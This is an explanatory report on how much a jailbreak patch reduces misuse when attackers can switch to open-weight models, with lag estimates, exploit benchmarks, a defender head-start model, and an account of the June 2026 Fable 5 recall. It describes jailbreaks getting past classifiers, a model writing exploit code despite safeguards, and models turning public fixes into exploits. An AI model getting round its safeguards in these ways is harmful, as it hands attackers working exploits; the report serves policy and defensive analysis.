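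Retraining on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost between $47 and $79. The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing as the 150-million-parameter one, although it was only 20 times as large. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. However, they trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and most of the data an attacker would need for protein models is public.

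Filtering training data doesn't always remove as much harmful knowledge as developers intend. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. The models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. On a test where guessing scores 25%, accuracy might fall from 55% to 45%, which would leave the model with a good deal of relevant knowledge. Scale AI and its academic partners found that harmful knowledge may also persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models, where common techniques can recover it.

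According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove most of a scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is particularly poorly suited to hacking, because removing the relevant knowledge would also make a model worse at finding and fixing security flaws, and probably worse at programming. Filtering is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of models such as GLM-5.3, whose main danger is in cybersecurity.

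A model trained without dangerous information can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats if the prompt contained the relevant text, as it would if the model had a search tool. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

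This limit matters less for a novice, who may not know which documents to look for or whether to trust them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models, though nobody had tested this directly in large models. If so, filtering would lower r for a novice who relies on the model's knowledge, but lower it much less for an expert who already has the papers.

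Some of the remaining protection has to come from outside the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends that governments secure the most dangerous pathogen data and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It suggests both may hold up better than data filtering or refusals as AI agents get better at programming, though it still favours using all of them together. An attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to get past the screening whether the advice came from a hosted model, a modified open-weight model or a textbook.

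## What an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model

A jailbreak unlocks only what a model can already do. If an attacker moves a jailbreak from a patched hosted model to an open-weight one, they get no more help than the open-weight model can give, however well the jailbreak transfers. They lose the difference between the two models' abilities on the task. In the formula from the opening section, r is what the attacker keeps.

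Using a jailbreak can lower r further. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that public jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the answers of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June. Attackers can avoid this loss by removing the model's refusals, and for some hacking tasks they don't need to. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tests of exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a known software flaw). For such tasks, r depends almost entirely on how capable the model is.

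### How evaluators measure the lag

Capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match what the best hosted models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index and compares when hosted and open-weight models reached the same level. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. The average gap in the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

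Estimates for single models are rough. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an Epoch uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model from November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind if its score is accurate. GPT-5.5, a hosted model released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2, which is inside Kimi K2.6's range.

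*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag on each benchmark separately, which keeps different skills apart. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every 5% of the maximum score and counts the months between the first hosted model and the first open-weight model to cross it. This method leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has reached yet, where the lag may be longest, so it could underestimate the lag.

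CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on many tasks, using a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In April, CAISI had found another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind, twice Epoch's average lag for the period.

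The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written and kept private, so developers could not have trained on the answers.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, and also tested models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which they have to carry out a whole attack. It measured the gap by comparing the release dates of open-weight and hosted models with similar results.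 AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Two later estimates of the lag in hacking ability are close to that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a hacking-only version of an Epoch index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights Moonshot published in November with one that Anthropic released about five months earlier, in June.

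| Date (2026) | Evaluator | Skill | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Overall | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
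| October | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December | AISI | Hacking, three cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

### Why one average misleads

A lag of four or six months can mean a negligible loss on one task and a very large one on another, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. CAISI tested the two hosted models with their outer filters switched off.

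| Task (benchmark) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Olympiad-level science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
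| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

The three models score nearly the same on exam questions, partly because the questions are now too easy to separate them. On exploits, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5. Someone who switched would therefore lose little help with difficult science questions but a great deal of help with producing a working exploit.

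The ratio of two scores still doesn't measure r, because ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 capabilities on the way to full control of a program, and an attacker may get little from the early ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The model earned 32% of the available credit but never reached the final stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The strongest hosted models reached it in 20 cases on average. For an attacker who needed a complete exploit of this kind, r was close to zero.

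The same model came closer in a simulated attack on a company network. It got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best. An attacker with time to try ten targets may need only one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder for every model.

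Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports independent results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The new version scored 95% on one hacking benchmark, up from 58%, and 67% on a set of difficult command-line tasks, up from 13%. An attacker's r for a particular task can therefore stay low for months and then rise sharply with a single release.

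Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance varies by task. In Moonshot's own comparison, it nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on those command-line tasks (65.7% against 66.4%). On a scientific version of the test, it was 25 points behind Opus 5.5 and 30 behind GPT-6 Astra. General rankings don't show this variation, and they go out of date quickly. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. By early December it trailed the top hosted models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). To find out what a jailbreak adds, a vendor has to compare models on the harmful task itself. Such a comparison was also part of the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable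 5.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Even within hacking, how much an attacker loses by switching depends on the step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview and distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting flaws already found.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind hosted models when it was released in August, which puts it level with those available before Mythos Preview appeared in April.

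The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and the rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release to companies securing their own software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

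If Epoch is right, a patch that stops attackers from using a leading hosted model to build exploits prevents more harm than one that stops them from using it to search for flaws. An attack needs both steps, so a novice who relies on a model for both is limited by the step the model does worse.

### Biology and the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could get from the model by retraining it. Its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice puzzles. They then compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models. The retrained model fell short of o3, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological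 capabilities already available in open-weight models.

On a biology test of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

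On that test, r was already close to 1 in August 2025. This is awkward for vendors, because their filters are strongest against biological misuse. But the test covers only part of what a biological attack requires, and models near the expert level may differ in ways it no longer detects.

The study covers 2025 models, and within about half a year the best open-weight models had passed o3, its main point of comparison, on Epoch's general index. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 three months later. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't show how dangerous the newer models would become after similar retraining in biology.

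Newer evidence on biology measures models' willingness to answer more than their ability to answer correctly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the result cannot be used to estimate r.

Some attackers would also need specialised biology software, which its developers may restrict. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether coding agents can rebuild restricted biology tools from published papers. If the best hosted agents can do this, safeguards on them would help protect the tools, but much less so if open-weight agents can do it too. Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak at scientific computing, which suggests that open-weight agents would do worse at this work than at ordinary programming, but this evidence is indirect.

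### Hardware, money and skill

Published figures for how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones describe the best open-weight models, which are too large for most people's own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 analysis, which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best hosted models within a year. An attacker limited to a home computer may therefore be up to a year behind, while one who can rent data-centre hardware is perhaps five or six months behind.

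Switching can save money. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the prices developers charge on their own services, where the attacker still needs an account. Running a private copy avoids the need for that account, but its cost depends on the hardware and how heavily the attacker uses it.

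A cheaper model may also take longer to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the hosted version's speed as 77 tokens per second, close to the average of 81 for comparable models. But the model generated 150 million tokens to complete the company's tests, compared with a median of 87 million. At those rates, it would take about 1.8 times as long to generate its output as a model with median output and average speed. The delay hardly matters for someone drafting a phishing email, but it could matter during an intrusion.

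Evaluators also have skills that many attackers lack. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers with some of the most powerful chips available and checked its set-up by reproducing the developer's published scores. A beginner who configures the model badly will get worse results. Hosted products usually come with web search, file handling and a place to run code, which anyone running a private copy has to set up themselves.

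Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical sophistication, financial capacity and time horizon. Time horizon matters because a group planning an attack for next year can wait for an open-weight model to catch up, so a patch hinders it less than it hinders an equally skilled group that wants to act this month.

### Whether blocked attackers switch

There is very little direct evidence of attackers switching to open-weight models. Threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely cover what people do after a ban, and nobody appears to have followed a group of banned users to see how many switched, opened a new account or gave up.

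The campaign against Sanae Takaichi comes closest to a case of attackers switching to an open-weight model after a hosted model refused. It apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, but its operators were already running open-weight models themselves, so the refusal may not have caused anyone to switch.

Criminal forums provide more cases but weaker evidence about each one. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion shift towards offline models, but Google's researchers found that forum users still rely on legitimate AI services. If open-weight models served their purposes as well, more of them would presumably have switched by now. But some may stay out of habit, or because hosted safeguards are still easy to get around.

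Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. They base this on simulated tests of what attackers could do with the model, and they do not estimate how many have switched to it. For now, any value of s is a guess, and a range such as 0.2 to 0.8 reflects that uncertainty better than a single number.

### How the loss shrinks over time

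Because open-weight models keep improving, a patch that removes most of the harm in its first month may remove much less later. In an example with invented inputs, r rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 over eight months as open-weight models catch up with the patched hosted model. The patch keeps blocking 99% of the harm on the hosted model (q = 0.99), and the share of blocked attackers who switch stays fixed.

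| Months after the patch | r | Hosted harm removed if half switch (s = 0.5) | Hosted harm removed if most switch (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 89% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 79% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 69% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 59% | 36% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |
| Average over the period | 0.6 | 69% | 51% |

With s = 0.5, the patch loses about five percentage points of its effect each month, even though the patch doesn't change. If open-weight models caught up in four months instead of eight, its average effect over the same eight months would fall from 69% to about 59%. Even after they caught up, the patch would remove half of the harm, because half of the blocked attackers never switch.

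Kimi's results suggest that progress on a particular task can be much less steady. If r stayed at 0.2 for four months and then jumped to 1, the patch would still remove an average of 69% of the harm for s = 0.5. But it would remove 89% for the first four months and 50% after that, a sudden drop that would surprise defenders who had expected a gradual decline.

The table follows one hosted model, while vendors keep releasing better ones. If hosted and open-weight models improve at the same speed, r measured against the newest hosted model and the share of harm that a patch removes can both stay constant while the remaining harm grows. Suppose r stays at 0.5 and the newest hosted model would enable 100 units of harm this year and 200 next year. An attacker who switches could then do 50 units this year and 100 next year. AISI's December results fit this pattern. It concluded that the gap had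 broadly held while openly available models had become better at hacking.

For some tasks, r reaches 1 and stays there. For example, once an open-weight model can write good enough phishing emails, a better hosted model gives the attacker little more, so patching the hosted model against phishing does little to reduce misuse.

### What defenders can do with the time

The lag gives defenders time to use the best models before attackers have anything equivalent. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how much this time helps defenders in cybersecurity. In its game, an AI company decides how long to let defenders use a new model before everyone else gets it. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws, each taking one action a week.

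To use a flaw, the attacker has to find it and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write a fix, test the fix and ship it, and then wait about nine more weeks for users to install it. Each step except shipping succeeds with a fixed probability per week that depends on the model, so a step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the weekly probability is 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks on average. The same calculation for the other cases, allowing one week for shipping, gives these averages.

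| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a fix after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3. The defender gets ahead if only the defender has the better model. The result is similar in the full game, where both sides choose their actions strategically. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely change. If the attacker stays one generation behind, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's losses fall by more than a quarter.

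Landolt and colleagues calculate that the company should give defenders 12 weeks of exclusive access in a case with one flaw and 24 weeks in a case with two. These durations depend on an assumed cost of delaying release and on weekly probabilities that the researchers estimated by asking GPT-5.1 to play a panel of five security experts. Some period of early access was still the best choice in 80–95% of simulations that varied those probabilities, so the case for early access is much stronger than the case for any particular length.

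The game leaves out competing developers, so the attacker gets the new capability only when the company decides. In practice, an equally capable open-weight model would end the defender's head start. Open-weight models currently lag by four to seven months, about as long as the calculation's recommended head start of 24 weeks. A jailbreak of the hosted model could end the head start sooner, and patching the jailbreak restores whatever time is left. The opening formula leaves out this benefit.

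Defenders have already used one such period. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations from April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can study a fix only after it ships, so their game may overstate how well defenders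 do when software is developed in public. Software makers can reduce this risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

People also disagree about whether defenders gain more from open-weight models than attackers do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different defenders. A five-month head start is long enough for a browser maker to fix many flaws and distribute the fixes, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may have installed only some of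 them when the open-weight models catch up.

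## The June 2026 recall of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government's response to a jailbreak led Anthropic to take its newest public model offline worldwide for almost three weeks. Anthropic later compared what the jailbreak had obtained from the model with what weaker models could do, including an open-weight model. An estimate of r depends on this comparison, which vendors rarely publish for a real jailbreak.

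### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public, so only its safeguards kept ordinary users from using hacking abilities that Anthropic ranks above those of any other model and nearly all human experts.

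Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

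Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

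In late June, the government let Mythos 5 return to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new safety classifier trained to block the technique in the Amazon report.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models. Many models less capable than Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight, from Opus 4.8 down to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model.

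Kimi K2.7 Code matters most here because no vendor can patch a private copy of it. Its weights are free to download from Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, 2026). SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, reports that a modified MIT licence covers both the code and the weights. When Moonshot introduced its modified licence with Kimi K2 in July 2025, the only added condition was that very large commercial products display the model's name, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Those terms would not hinder an attacker.

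Hardware might limit who can use Moonshot's model. Its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so few people could run it at home. Others could pay Moonshot $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, but they would then be using a hosted service.

Kimi K2.7 is worse at coding than the leading hosted models. On one of the coding tests that Moonshot AI reports, it scored 53.6, compared with 63.8 for Opus 4.8 and 69.1 for GPT-5.5. It could still find the flaws in the Amazon report, which suggests that they were easy to find. Therefore r was apparently close to 1 for this task, though it would be much lower for many other tasks.

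According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 on June 12, the day of the export order and at least a day after Amazon had contacted the government. Kimi K2.7 is the only open-weight model Anthropic names, so Anthropic's comparison doesn't show that an open-weight model could do the task when the Amazon researchers first did it. One probably could, since even Haiku 4.5 managed the exploit.

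A bigger reservation is that Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It wanted its product back on sale, and a finding that the jailbreak exposed nothing special helped its case. Its account also omits how many attempts each model needed, how much direction the testers provided and how many false alarms came with the correct answers, all of which affect r. A model that lists the right flaw among 50 wrong ones is much less useful to an attacker than one that lists it alone. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a repeat of the test.

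Anthropic's description of the jailbreak also changed. On June 12 it said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code only in its June 30 account, where it described everything the technique produced as routine defensive work. However, its own published rules list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the practical danger was small, but the safeguards had still let through something they were meant to stop.

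### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable allowing. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be of this minor kind. A jailbreak that unblocked a specific harmful behaviour would be more serious, and a universal jailbreak would be the most serious.

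Anthropic later published the categories behind these boundaries. Fable 5 should block prohibited uses such as writing ransomware. For now it should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who is asking. "Low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, is mostly acceptable in principle, but Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. It should allow debugging, secure coding and other benign work.

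The new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

The opening formula gives the share of hosted harm that a patch removes as q(1 − s·r). If an open-weight model does the task equally well, then r = 1 and the share is q(1 − s). With q = 0.99, as in the table, that share depends almost entirely on s, the fraction of blocked attackers who switch. The table compares this case with a jailbreak that exposes abilities other models mostly lack (r = 0.1), using invented values of s.

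| Share of blocked attackers who switch (s) | Harm removed if an open-weight model is just as good (r = 1) | Harm removed if it is a very poor substitute (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 91% |

Setting q at 0.99 likely overstates the patch's effect, because Anthropic's figure is for one specific technique and an attacker whose prompt stops working can try a variation.

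When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system also notifies the user and automatically sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user gets an equally good answer without doing anything. If s includes moves to another hosted model, it may therefore be close to 1 for this task, and the patch may remove almost no harm.

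That is consistent with Anthropic's aim for the safeguards, which was to keep people from using abilities that only its strongest model has. If a jailbreak let Fable 5 build exploits that no other model could, an attacker would lose that ability if the request were sent to Opus 4.8 or if they switched to Kimi K2.7. A patch that blocked 99% of such attempts would remove over 90% of the harm even if most blocked attackers switched models, and there would be far more harm to remove. The patch would stay this effective until another available model caught up. In hacking, open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to do so.

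The patch's false alarms inconvenience legitimate programmers equally whether r is low or close to 1. That inconvenience may be reasonable when r is low, because attackers can't easily get around the protection, but the patch provides much less protection when r is close to 1.

The formula also applies to the shutdown, with q = 1 because taking a model offline blocks every jailbreak of it. With r = 1 and s = 0.5, this removes 50% of the harm from the Amazon technique, compared with 49.5% for the classifier. The extra half a percentage point could hardly justify withdrawing a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Any good argument for the recall therefore has to rest on the possibility that a shutdown also blocks undiscovered jailbreaks that would expose abilities no other model has.

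### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The administration justified the order on national security grounds, saying that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Nolan also mentions reported concerns about unauthorised access from China. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as comparable threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. On this reasoning, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because officials were worried about what else a jailbreak might let a much more capable model do.

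They also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks denies that the recall was connected to the company's earlier clashes with the government and calls the issue easy to resolve. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

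It was less clear what would satisfy them. A mid-June news report quoted by Willison (2026) described two options. The first was to make sure that Anthropic's models can't be jailbroken, which might be impossible according to the report. A source in the report described the second as a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". On current evidence, no vendor could meet the first condition, since the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

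Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

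Security experts disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought AI models had to be able to help defenders this way, and called the government's response far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not entirely independent, but she was one of the few outsiders to comment after reading it.

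CNAS provides some evidence that the safeguards were less secure than Anthropic's public statements suggested. Citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, it says that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could still be true if this one worked on only some kinds of request. But the institute's quick progress gave officials a reason to think that a few more days of work might produce something worse than what the Amazon report described.

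The available evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, since even a small, old model could write the exploit. On June 12, however, officials had a warning from a major technology company and no independent comparison with other models. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for such reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variations, run it on models from across the industry and match the response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks or a shutdown, and could include strengthening likely targets. Officials would then have much the same comparison that Anthropic made, but from agencies with less interest in the result.

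Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities* that the universal jailbreaks the UK institute found in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July appeared at least as severe as the one that had led to export controls on Fable 5. This made the June order look harder to apply consistently. If a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, a universal one would seem to as well, unless GPT-5.6 was much less capable at hacking. Officials had given roughly that explanation for not restricting other models, but they were referring to the models available in June.

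### Pliny's claims

A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, which Pliny said came from a method using several AI agents. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also distinguished persuading a model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, from getting past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

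In July Pliny made the broader claim of having a method that works on all leading models, but nobody appears to have confirmed it publicly. The most relevant independent evidence comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak of either that would cost less than about $14,000. FAR.AI did jailbreak the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

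This makes Pliny's claim less likely but doesn't refute it. FAR.AI could test only the attacks it knew about, which wouldn't include Pliny's method if it was kept private. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 the same month, so FAR.AI's result is better read as a lower bound on the cost of the attacks it tried than as proof that no jailbreak existed.

If Pliny's method is real, every vendor would need the details to block it, but a jailbreaker may have no good way to share them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable channel for reporting jailbreaks, and recommends borrowing the security industry's rules for disclosing software flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model, but that covers only one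 company's product.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the security industry had already faced this problem with software flaws, which it also can't eliminate and so has to rank. It usually ranks them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

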